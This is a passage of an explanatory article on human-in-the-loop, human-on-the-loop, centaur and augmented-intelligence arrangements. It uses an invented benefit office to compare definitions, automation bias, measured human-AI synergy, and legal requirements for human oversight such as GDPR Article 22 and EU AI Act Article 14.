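# Human-in-the-loop, centaur and augmented intelligence: what the terms mean and what each asks of a design

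## Three terms and the questions they answer

Human-in-the-loop, centaur and augmented intelligence are terms for ways that people and AI systems produce decisions together. In a human-in-the-loop system, no decision is made unless a person contributes. A centaur is a person and a machine sharing a task, each doing the part they do better. Augmented intelligence is AI meant to improve a person's thinking and decisions, not to replace them.

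The "loop" in human-in-the-loop comes from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Sheridan's drawings of supervisory control extended a circuit of sensors and motors to include a human operator. "Centaur" comes from chess, as a nickname for a player who consults a computer program during the game. "Augmented intelligence" goes back to the engineer Douglas Engelbart and his 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) sets that report beside J.C.R. Licklider's slightly earlier idea of the computer as a colleague.

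Writers often treat the terms as synonyms. *Recommending Actionable Strategies* (2025), which describes a recommender system for company strategists, uses "human-in-the-loop" and "centaur systems" as two names for one paradigm. It places its own design in that paradigm because the design augments the way people already decide. This need not be a mistake, since one design can fit all three descriptions. But readers go wrong when they take one label as evidence for something that only another implies, for instance when they assume that requiring a person's signature improves decisions.

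### A benefit office in three versions

Take an invented public office that decides 1,000 benefit claims a week with an AI model. A full audit later shows the right answer to each claim. The model alone gets 900 right and a caseworker alone gets 850. (Real offices rarely have such an audit, which is the main reason for inventing one.)

The office's decision process is the chain of human and automated steps that turns a case into a decision. Here it starts when the completed claim reaches the model and ends when the decision letter takes effect. If it started in the post room instead, the clerk who types in the claimant's details would be just as necessary to the decision as anyone who judges the claim. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes the general point that how a system is classified depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process.

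In the first version of the office, the model proposes an outcome for every claim and the caseworker must sign before the letter goes out. She is in the loop, which determines where she acts in the process but little else. She may spend twenty minutes on each file or sign the whole pile in a morning.

In the second version, the caseworker and the model split the claims by type. The model settles those that depend on figures in the tax records, and the caseworker settles those that depend on a doctor's letter or an unusual household. This is the centaur arrangement, provided each is better at its own share. The totals of 900 and 850 don't establish that, because they don't show which claims the errors were in. No human is in the loop for the claims the model settles.

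In the third version, the model finds the rule that applies, points out a missing document, and sets out the best case against the caseworker's first view. It proposes no outcome, and she makes the decision. This is augmented intelligence. The term describes a purpose, so the test is whether her own decisions improve.

That improvement may even come at a different time from the decision. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), which maps research on chess, separates centaur play from cases in which a machine adds to a person's competence and the person then decides without it. An office could use its model only to train caseworkers on last year's claims, then switch it off while they decide new ones. The office would have augmented its caseworkers without using a machine in the decisions.

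Position, division of work and purpose can therefore vary independently. The table adds two more versions of the office, one that fits all three terms and one that fits none.

| How the office works | Human-in-the-loop? | Centaur? | Augmented intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker must sign each of the model's proposals | Yes | No, both judge the whole claim | Not by virtue of the signature |
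| Caseworker and model split the claims by type | Only for her share | Yes, if each is better at its share | No |
| Model helps the caseworker to reason, and she decides | Yes | Only if finding rules and gaps counts as a share of the task | Yes |
| Model checks the figures; caseworker judges the evidence and signs; the model also shows her the weak points in her reasoning | Yes | Yes, if each is better at its part | Yes |
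| Model sends every letter unless a caseworker stops it | No | No | No |

The arrangement in the last row is usually called human-on-the-loop. The system issues decisions by default, and a person can stop or change them.

A person's position in the loop does not determine how they think with the machine. Baum and Laux compare a judge who receives a risk score with a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display. In both cases, nothing happens without the person. But the judge can weigh the score against her own legal reasoning, while the surgeon sees tissue boundaries that she could not see without the display. If the person is there to provide an independent check, the judge is much better placed to do so. The same contrast can arise in an office between a caseworker who reads the file first and one who sees only the model's summary of it.

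Prakash and Mathewson (2020), in *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, use human-in-the-loop more loosely, for any system in which people assist an AI at some point in its life cycle and the AI is the dominant partner. An image classifier qualifies because people collected its training pictures and debugged it. The benefit model that sends every letter by itself would also qualify, so long as people helped to build it. Prakash and Mathewson class an e-mail assistant as machine-in-the-loop because its user makes the final choice, which suggests that even the office with the compulsory signature would not count as human-in-the-loop. Their definition is coherent, but it concerns who helps whom over a system's lifetime, while a claimant who reads "human in the loop" on a letter presumably wants to know whether a person had to act on her claim.

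Wilson and colleagues think the phrase is actively harmful here. They call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a mention of a human in the loop suggests safety but doesn't explain what that human does or whether it has an effect. Their case is mostly conceptual, and they don't count how often this happens. Still, the office example shows how easily it could, because "a caseworker signs every decision" is true of both the caseworker who reads for twenty minutes and the one who clears the pile before lunch.

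### Automation bias and the three results to compare

Those two caseworkers differ partly in automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, without enough checking. Suppose the model recommends refusing a claim because it has misread a payslip. The caseworker sees a plausible reason and signs without opening the payslip. Now suppose the model normally flags undeclared income but raises no flag on this claim. She takes the missing flag to mean there is none to find. This second kind of bias is probably harder to notice, since nothing on the screen prompts her to check.

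People also sometimes rely too little on AI systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of experiments, describes both overreliance, where people use a system's suggestions as strong guidelines without seeking more information, and underreliance, where they ignore good suggestions because they dislike automation. So a caseworker who often departs from the model's suggestions is not necessarily careful.

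If automation bias leads the caseworker to sign every decision unread, 900 claims come out right, 50 more than she would manage alone. A manager who compares only the results before and after the model was introduced will see a success, although the caseworker's signature added nothing and is now on 100 wrong decisions.

Seeing this requires three results: the person alone, the machine alone, and the pair. Vaccaro and colleagues name two comparisons among them. Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy means that it does better than either the person or the machine alone. If the signature version of the office gets 870 claims right a week, there is augmentation, because the caseworker alone gets 850, but no synergy, because the model alone gets 900. At 920 there would be both.

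Augmentation in this measured sense differs from augmented intelligence. The caseworker who signs claims without reading them produces an augmentation of 50 claims a week but hasn't thought about any of them.

Whether a human-AI pair shows synergy can depend on the task. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an earlier study that changed the task but kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone reached 73% accuracy, people alone 55%, and the pair 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone reached 73%, people alone 81%, and the pair 90%. Both pairs show augmentation, beating people alone by 14 and 9 percentage points respectively. Only the bird pair shows synergy, because it also beat the AI alone. Without the results for the AI alone, the hotel task would have looked like the greater success.

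To explain this, they hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine, and that people who are bad at it are not. The two tasks also differ in other ways. If they are right, the benefit office has some reason to worry, because its model is better at the task than the people working with it.

On average across many experiments, the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two, as in the hotel example and unlike the bird example. The standard measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples; a g of 0.5 means that one group did better by half a standard deviation. Pooling 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found g = 0.64 for the pair against the person alone and g = −0.23 for the pair against whichever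 of the two was better alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI on almost entirely different studies and found 0.53 and −0.35 for the same two comparisons.

The second figure of the newer pair deserves less confidence than the first. It rests on only 171 of 1,955 effect sizes, because few comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers. The negative sign is believable because it agrees with the earlier review. Its size can't be used to predict the effect in a particular office, because results varied enormously between experiments.

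An office may have good reasons to care only about augmentation. If the law requires a person to decide, the office can't get the model's 900 by letting it decide alone, so it needs to know whether the caseworker does better with the model than without it. Measuring the model alone is still worthwhile because it shows how much the requirement reduces or improves accuracy. The office can then debate whether the other things a person brings justify any loss. Accuracy isn't all that matters, and a simple count treats a family wrongly refused and a claim wrongly paid as the same mistake.

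### The ten-level scale of automation

Before these terms spread, engineers classified arrangements between people and machines in finer gradations. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far. They used a ten-level scale, adapted from earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank, on which the machine's authority increases with each level.

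At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5, in the wording Baum and Laux quote, it "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upward the computer acts without waiting. At level 7 it must then inform the person, at level 8 it informs her only if she asks, and at level 9 it informs her only if its own program determines that it should. At level 10 it ignores her.

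A designer can set a separate level for each of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The benefit office, for example, might gather tax records with no human involvement but keep the choice of outcome at level 4.

The scale has no obvious place for the other two terms. An office that splits claims by type between a model and a caseworker is near level 10 for the model's share and near level 1 for the caseworker's, and an average would describe neither. The scale also leaves out purpose, since a single suggestion at level 4 may sharpen a caseworker's reasoning or replace it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the single line itself, because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. His framework, as Tong summarises it, puts control and automation on separate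 axes. A digital camera can be high on both, since it automates light sensing and stabilisation but leaves the photographer in close control of the picture.

Baum and Laux make a narrower criticism, that the scale presents the step from level 5 to level 6 as just one more increment. They argue that the person's role changes in kind there, because every decision needs her approval at level 5, while at level 6 she can veto a decision but doesn't have to act.

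The two levels could be hard to tell apart on an ordinary day in the benefit office, because the caseworker sees the same proposals on the same screen and clicks on some of them. The difference appears if she is ill for a week and nobody replaces her. At level 5, no letters go out and 1,000 claimants wait. At level 6, all 1,000 letters go out when the veto period ends, and about 100 of them are wrong.

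## Human-in-the-loop: a person whose step the decision needs

The example of the sick caseworker tests whether decisions still get made when a person is removed. Baum and Laux use a version of this test to define "in the loop" and "on the loop". For most of the history of "human-in-the-loop", people used the phrase without such a test and applied it to several different jobs.

### From pilots to data labellers

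Control engineers first treated the operator as a component of a closed loop, a circuit in which a system's output feeds back into its input. For example, a pilot sees the aircraft's nose drop, pulls the stick and looks again. Beals (1952), in *The human operator as a link in closed-loop control systems*, called for engineers and bioscientists to work more closely together to understand the operator. McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, described a loop of a machine and "an actively participating human operator".

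Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a series for NASA, gave a whole volume the title "Man in the Loop". He represented the pilot by an equation, so that engineers could check whether a rocket would fly stably before they put anyone in it. For a pilot who works to close the gap between where the vehicle is and where it should be, the equation is

$$Y_p = K_p\, e^{-j\omega\tau}\, \frac{T_L\, j\omega + 1}{(T_n\, j\omega + 1)(T_I\, j\omega + 1)}$$

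$Y_p$ relates the pilot's control movements to the error he sees, $\omega$ is the frequency at which that error varies, and $j$ is the imaginary unit. $K_p$ is the strength of his reaction, $\tau$ is his reaction time (normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds), and $T_n$ is the lag of his nerves and muscles, for which engineers commonly used 0.1 seconds. $T_L$ describes how far he anticipates the error, and $T_I$ how far he smooths it out. The pilot steers the vehicle himself rather than approving anyone's proposals, and he adjusts $K_p$, $T_L$ and $T_I$ to suit it, which a fixed component can't do.

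Smith considered two roles for this pilot. In the first, the pilot would sit between the error signal and the engines, so that nothing steered the rocket without him. In the second, the rocket would fly itself while the pilot monitored it and took over when he chose. Smith discussed both under "Man in the Loop", so the confusion between a necessary person and an optional one dates back to at least 1967.

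He also described a kind of simulation that engineers still call human-in-the-loop. Test pilots sit in a mock cockpit while a computer reproduces the vehicle's motion, and they rate the controls from 1 (excellent) to 10 (catastrophic). Engineers change the instruments until the rating is 3 or better. The pilot is necessary to the test, but his decisions have no effect outside it.

Computers then moved between the operator and the process. This arrangement is called supervisory control, and Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace it to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. There were now two loops, one between the computer and the process and another between the operator and the computer, so "the loop" became ambiguous. According to the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983), a plant operator could "become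 part of the control loop by switching to manual control", which implies that an operator who only watched the displays was outside it. Hancock and colleagues, by contrast, write of "human-in-the-loop systems" at every degree of automation.

Writers on weapons tried to distinguish levels of human control by changing the preposition. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and fires only on a person's command. A human-on-the-loop weapon fires under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon fires without any human input. The US Air Force was already planning to move from "in" to "on". In its 2009 forecast for unmanned aircraft, which Harris discusses in *Out of the Loop*, it said that people were still in the loop on strike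 missions. But in a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, the Air Force said it expected people increasingly to be "on the loop", which it explained as "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

People who distinguish these terms by preposition still don't share a vocabulary. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with those of a 2012 US directive, which also counts weapons with a human supervisor as "autonomous weapon systems". Human Rights Watch counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

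In machine learning, the term also covers people who may never see a decision. In active learning, a model selects the examples it predicts with the least confidence, and a person labels them. Companies that sell AI products have since used the term more broadly. In 2025, the Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* listed three meanings: a person may instruct a chatbot or agent, take over at key moments, or check the finished work. OpenAI's agent Operator, for instance, handed control back to the user to enter passwords and payment details. The article also mentioned the people who label training data and score a model's answers. "Human in the loop" can therefore refer to someone who labelled pictures two years ago, someone who must approve a payment today, or someone who watches a dashboard.

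### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux limit their definitions to people who are involved while a system is in use. This excludes a person who labels pictures to train the system, unless the process in question is the training itself.

Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop of a decision process if and only if no possible course of that process can effectively generate a decision without her contribution. A default course is what happens when nobody outside the process steps in. A person is on the loop if every default course generates a decision, but in some other possible course her intervention prevents, modifies or overrides the decision, or changes the process itself. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

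"No possible course" is a demanding condition. If the benefit office's software asks the caseworker for comments but sends the letter after two days whether or not she has replied, she isn't in the loop, even though she may improve many letters. The word "effectively" also matters, because a letter that a model drafts without her isn't yet a decision if it has no force until she signs it.

An approval requirement and a veto window are adjacent on the ten-level scale, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind. Their argument depends on separating a single decision from the process that produces it. Suppose the caseworker uses her veto window to change 30 of the week's 1,000 letters. She was necessary to those 30, just as she would have been if her signature were compulsory, but the other 970 would have gone out the same without her. Under a signature rule, she is necessary to all 1,000,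 including those she would never have changed. Someone who looked only at the 30 changed letters couldn't tell which rule the office had.

An office can make the veto easier to use by extending the window from a minute to a month or by sending reminders. The decision still doesn't need the caseworker, though, because the letters go out even if the caseworker is ill.

The two rules also leave different records. A signature rule produces 1,000 acts by the caseworker, even if she signs without thinking. Under a veto rule, her silence on 970 letters could mean that she read them and agreed or that she never read them. Baum and Laux think attentive silence has some value, because an attentive watcher would have stopped a bad letter, but it makes no causal difference to a good letter that goes out.

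Requiring a person to approve every decision isn't necessarily safer than having a person monitor the system and step in when needed. Baum and Laux think that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better than someone who approves everything. But monitoring is difficult because the person must stay alert to a process she isn't shaping, a problem they connect to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Hancock and colleagues describe two reasons people respond worse when automation fails. They become complacent, and they remember an action less well if they didn't come up with it themselves. This isn't inevitable. In a 2010 study that they cite, more automation improved routine performance without necessarily making the response to failures worse. Good displays and training may help. A compulsory signature probably wouldn't help with memory, since a caseworker who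 signs ready-made proposals hasn't come up with them either.

Smith had noticed a related problem with his optional pilot. To take over a control loop, the pilot has to follow it as closely as if he were flying, so a designer may decide to make him an essential part of it after all. Smith saw that the drawback is giving pilots tasks that an automatic system could have done efficiently.

### Correcting decisions during, after and before

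Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop involvement by when the person can act. In synchronous involvement, she can intervene before a particular decision takes effect. In asynchronous involvement, she reviews decisions afterwards, for example in a weekly audit, and changes how the system makes future decisions. In anticipatory involvement, she sets limits in advance on what the system may decide, and doesn't watch it make decisions.

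If a claim is refused on Tuesday because of a misread payslip, a caseworker with synchronous control can stop the letter. An auditor who finds the error on Friday can have the payslip reader repaired, which helps next week's claimants but leaves Tuesday's refusal in place. A supervisor who ruled in January that the model may never refuse a claim based on a payslip alone would have prevented the refusal without knowing about the claimant.

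Anticipatory involvement needs a boundary, because otherwise every programmer who made a design choice would be on the loop. Baum and Laux require that the person act while the system is in service, with its particular setting in mind, and be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. The supervisor's January rule qualifies if she can change it in February, but a limit that the supplier fixed permanently before delivery is ordinary design.

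Baum and Laux hold that only synchronous involvement can make a person necessary to an individual decision, because auditors and rule-setters act on the process as a whole. This is clearly true of the auditor, who acts after the decision is made, but less clearly true of the supervisor. Without her rule, Tuesday's claimant would have been refused, so in an everyday sense the rule changed that decision. Baum and Laux can reply that the rule was part of the process by Tuesday and that the supervisor did nothing in that run. The reply is consistent, but it shows that the distinction depends on what one counts as part of the process.

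They expect anticipatory control to matter most for AI agents, which may act too fast and too often for anyone to review each action. It also changes the person's task, because someone who reviews decisions, live or afterwards, judges whether a decision was acceptable, while someone who sets limits judges whether the permitted decisions are the right ones. A claimant therefore learns very little from the term "on the loop" alone, since it covers both a person who could have stopped her letter and one who reads the logs in December.

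### Hard cases

A caseworker who has to sign off on each decision is in the loop, even if the sign-off is routine and she never refuses. Baum and Laux count a mandatory endorsement as a gate "however routine". The same must hold if she approves the week's 1,000 claims with a single click, because nothing goes out until she does. But if she sets the software to add her signature automatically, later decisions no longer need her, even though her name is still on every letter.

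Suppose an office employs five caseworkers, any of whom may sign a decision. Read literally, the definition would put none of them in the loop, because a colleague could always sign instead. The definition makes more sense when applied to the role, since each decision still needs a caseworker to sign it.

A ten-second veto window is harder to classify. The caseworker has time to press "stop", so she can intervene and is on the loop. But she needs twenty minutes to read a file properly, and in ten seconds she can catch only obvious errors, such as an award of a million pounds. Baum and Laux's definition doesn't specify how good the opportunity to intervene must be. Yet they write that the driver of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency is not "meaningfully" on the loop in the synchronous sense, because the braking is too fast to correct. The word "meaningfully" implies a standard for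 the person's capacity to intervene, which the definition leaves out. Ten seconds gives the caseworker more capacity than the driver has, but less than she would have with enough time to read the file.

Smith gives a reason to distinguish the time needed to take control from the time needed to use it well. He reported that a pilot might need 15 to 30 seconds to adapt his responses to the vehicle, a delay that could be catastrophic in an emergency. That figure for rockets doesn't apply to paperwork, but the same distinction does, because pressing "stop" takes a second and finding the misread payslip takes much longer.

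Whether an operator is in the loop does not depend on how much time they have to decide. As Human Rights Watch described Israel's Iron Dome missile defence in 2012, the system recommended a response and an operator had to decide almost instantly whether to give the command to fire. That operator is in the loop because nothing launches without the command. The American C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, is less clear. Human Rights Watch cites a US Army publication in which an operator "certifies" each target, which would be a gate. It also quotes the military writer Peter W. Singer, who says that the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it, which would be a switch. The answer depends on whether the gun fires if the operator does nothing.

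Baum and Laux classify a batch review before release as synchronous, "with latency", because the caseworker can still act before the letters take effect, even though she reads a day's decisions together, as in an asynchronous audit. This seems right if the batch goes out at five o'clock whether or not she has opened it. If the batch can't leave until she releases it, she is in the loop under their own rule about mandatory sign-offs. Their example, decisions "released only after batch review", could describe either arrangement.

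A car can put one driver in several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, the car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It picks routes around traffic by itself but lets her override them, so she is on the loop for routing. She can't correct the emergency braking as it happens, but if she can adjust its sensitivity, she has anticipatory control. To ask whether the car has a human in the loop is therefore to ask about no decision in particular. (One person holding several roles also raises problems for oversight, which come up in the next section.)

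Even the lane change needs a qualification. If the driver ignores the request, the car stays in its lane and may miss a motorway exit, which is also an outcome. She is in the loop only if "decision" means a change of lane. The benefit office could exploit the same ambiguity. Suppose it makes no award without a caseworker's signature, but automatically refuses any claim that nobody signs within a month. The caseworker is then in the loop for awards but at most on the loop for refusals, which presumably worry claimants more.

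### Where the process begins and ends

If the caseworker must sign every letter, redrawing the boundaries of the process changes who is in the loop, as with the post room clerk, even though everyone's work stays the same.

| Where the process begins | Where it ends | Whose step the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant applies | The letter takes effect | The claimant, the clerk who types in her details, and the caseworker |
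| The completed claim reaches the model | The letter takes effect | The caseworker |
| The completed claim reaches the model | The model's recommendation appears on screen | Nobody |

If the process begins with the application, every benefit office has a human in the loop, because it decides no claim until someone makes one. Under the loosest of the industry meanings that Axios lists, a chatbot that waits for a prompt also has a human in the loop, since it needs a user much as the office needs a claimant. In both cases, the person who satisfies the definition only supplies the question.

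Ending the process early has the opposite effect. Baum and Laux mention a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If the score is the decision, a bank employee who later approves the loan is in the loop of the lending process but not of the scoring process, and she may have little to add if the bank follows the score.

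The end point of the process can also turn an audit into live control, even when the auditor's files and working hours stay the same. The Friday auditor is asynchronous if the process ends when a refusal takes effect, but synchronous if refusals take effect only after a two-week appeal period in which she can withdraw them.

Baum and Laux don't offer a rule for choosing where the process starts and ends. A claimant who wants to know whether a person had to act on her claim would do best to start at the completed claim and end when the letter binds her. An office describing itself might prefer other boundaries. So a statement that there is a human in the loop is informative only if it names the decision and where the process starts and ends.

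The definitions apply cleanly to some offices only if their work is treated as more than one process. If a model settles 600 claims and refers 400 to a caseworker, she isn't in the loop for the claims as a whole, because the model decides 600 of them without her. Treated as a separate process, the 400 referred claims do have her in the loop. If she can't intervene in the other 600, she is neither in nor on the loop for those.

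### Who is in charge: AI-in-the-loop

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, draw the line by who controls the decision. In what they call a human-in-the-loop system, the AI is in charge, and people feed it labels, corrections or advice. They argue that several systems which go by that name are really the reverse, with a person in charge and the AI supporting her. These they call AI-in-the-loop. (Prakash and Mathewson's "machine-in-the-loop" is a close relative.)

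Natarajan and colleagues give two examples. In the first, an AI recommends videos. A person may correct it when it shows something unsuitable, and the AI takes the correction into account, but it still chooses what to show. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury to a patient with diabetes, and an AI suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. The physician decides what to do. She may answer that the patient is in acute pain and that relieving it comes first, or she may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription. They add that her practice would exist without the AI, which only makes the practice more efficient and possibly more effective.

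Natarajan and colleagues call the recommender human-in-the-loop, but under Baum and Laux's definitions the term fits the physician's case instead. Video recommendations go out by default, so the person who can correct them is on the loop. If her corrections affect only later recommendations, she is on the loop asynchronously. The physician is in the loop because no prescription is issued without her.

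The disagreement is smaller than the names suggest. Baum and Laux test a system by removing the person. Natarajan and colleagues' main criterion is control, but their remark about the physician's practice suggests the opposite test, removing the AI. A designer can use both tests together.

| System | Without the person | Without the AI | Baum and Laux | Natarajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
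| Video recommender that people correct | Recommendations continue | No recommendations | On the loop | Human-in-the-loop |
| Physician with an AI adviser | No prescription | The physician still prescribes | In the loop | AI-in-the-loop |
| Benefit office: caseworker studies each file, then signs | No letters | She decides, more slowly | In the loop | AI-in-the-loop |
| Benefit office: caseworker signs unread and has forgotten how to assess a claim | No letters | No letters worth sending | In the loop | Unclear |

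The last row is unclear because Natarajan and colleagues treat authority and control as one thing. The caseworker who signs without reading has the authority to refuse the letter, but the model has control because its proposal always becomes the decision. Judged by authority, the office is AI-in-the-loop, though that label overstates her role. Judged by actual influence, it is human-in-the-loop, though she contributes only a signature. Baum and Laux's test gives a definite answer here, but it gives the same answer for a caseworker who studies every file.

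Scope matters to Natarajan and colleagues as well. They describe human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop systems as nested, because the narrower tasks in a domain tend to be well defined and suit an AI, while the broader ones tend to be loosely defined and suit a person. Spotting dangerous drug combinations suits a human-in-the-loop system, in their sense, while general diagnosis suits an AI-in-the-loop one. A hospital could therefore put an AI in charge of checking prescriptions within a process that a physician runs. Natarajan and colleagues use scope to guide the choice of a design, whereas Baum and Laux treat boundaries as something to set before describing an existing design.

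Both papers are conceptual. Baum and Laux chose not to do a broad literature review, and Natarajan and colleagues call theirs a "blue sky" paper, so neither shows how most people use the phrase or whether teams that adopt their terms build better systems. Readers should therefore judge the terms by the questions they help to answer.

Baum and Laux's definitions are better for checking a claim about a system in use. An inspector can look at what happens to a letter when nobody touches it, without having to judge whether the person or the AI is in charge. Natarajan and colleagues' definitions are better for working out what could go wrong. Where the AI is in charge and people advise it, an adviser may be mistaken or malicious, so the system needs a way to judge its advisers' credibility. Where a person is in charge, she may misread the AI's output or trust it only when it agrees with her, so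 it matters more that she can understand how the AI reached its suggestion. Natarajan and colleagues also want the two kinds of system evaluated differently, which bears on whether a label changes a design. A hospital buying the AI that advises the physician could use Baum and Laux's definitions to establish that no prescription will go out while she is away, and Natarajan and colleagues' to see that it should test how physicians respond to the warnings as well as how often the warnings are right.

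## Human oversight: what law and ethics ask beyond presence

An inspector can confirm that no letter leaves the benefit office without a caseworker's signature and still not know whether anyone oversees the model. People who treat the signature as proof of oversight rely on an argument like this:

1. A person must approve every decision.
2. A person who approves a decision has judged whether it is right.
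3. A person who judges every decision, and can refuse to approve it, oversees the system.
4. Therefore, a person oversees the system.

The second premise is false, because a decision can require a person's approval even if that person exercises no judgment. Baum and Laux hold that someone who must click "approve" every time, but does so without thinking, is in the loop without being an overseer. The third premise is also doubtful, since a caseworker may judge every claim as honestly as she can and still lack the document that would show her an error.

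The second premise can fail even when caseworkers are diligent. Reviewing 1,000 claims a week at 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, the work of about nine full-time caseworkers. Two caseworkers could still sign all 1,000 files, but they would have less than five minutes for each.

Human oversight is supervision by someone who is prepared and in a position to notice and correct a system's errors. Lawmakers have tried several wordings to ensure it.

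### What the laws require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that, read literally, laws restricting "solely" automated decisions do not apply once a human is even nominally involved. An office therefore has an incentive to add a signature. Regulators read the article more strictly. Green quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and from the UK's regulator that Article 22 still covers a decision that someone has merely "rubberstamped".

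In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA's credit scores can themselves be automated decisions if the lender draws strongly on them, so a nominal decision-maker at the bank doesn't take them outside Article 22. By the same reasoning, a model's proposal that the caseworker nearly always follows might count as the decision. But SCHUFA and the lenders were separate companies, and a court might treat an office that runs its own model differently.

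The UK has since written the stricter reading into law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act also loosened the restriction on solely automated decisions. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which many benefit claims contain.

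Article 14 of the EU AI Act starts from the system's design. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote the five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, from the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024:

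- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies. The caseworker should know, for instance, if the model often misreads handwritten payslips.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. This duty requires awareness of the bias, which doesn't guarantee freedom from it.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "87%", she needs to know what the figure measures.
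- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. For a factory robot that state is fairly obvious. A benefit office that halts its model leaves claimants without money, so it needs a plan for deciding claims by hand.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so their content depends on the case. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find the list in Article 14 uneven, with a concrete stop button next to a vague duty to understand limitations. They also note that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. In the case of the misread payslip, a caseworker could interpret the output perfectly and never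 learn that the model had used the wrong income.

Deciding who is eligible for public benefits is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the invented office would have to comply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

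The US Defense Department uses a different standard for weapons. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment when deciding where and for how long to use a weapon that then selects its own targets, so an operator need not approve each shot.

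| Provision | Must a person approve each decision? | Would an unread signature be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Often, unless an exception applies | Perhaps by its letter, but not according to regulators |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Usually not, if the other safeguards are in place | No, if the involvement isn't "meaningful" |
| EU AI Act Article 14 | No, except for some biometric identification | No |
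| US Directive 3000.09 | No | No, since the standard is judgment |

None of these provisions uses the phrase "human-in-the-loop", which commentators have added. The opinion piece *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes the AI Act as requiring a "human in the loop" with competence, training and authority. The Act does include those three qualities. But a company that relies on the phrase to work out its duties may build an approval step that Article 14 doesn't require and neglect the monitoring it does require.

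### Four conditions for effective oversight

"Effective" and "meaningful" are no clearer than "solely" until someone defines them. Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

The caseworker has causal power if she can make a real difference to the system or its effects, for example if her refusal to sign stops the letter. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A "return to model" button would also be a pseudo-option if the same letter always came back the next day.

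Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. She needs to see the payslip, but she doesn't need to understand every part of the model. If she sees the proposed refusal first, it acts as an anchor, and she will tend to notice facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues mention showing the system's output only after the person has formed her own view. That takes longer, so the office saves less time than it hoped.

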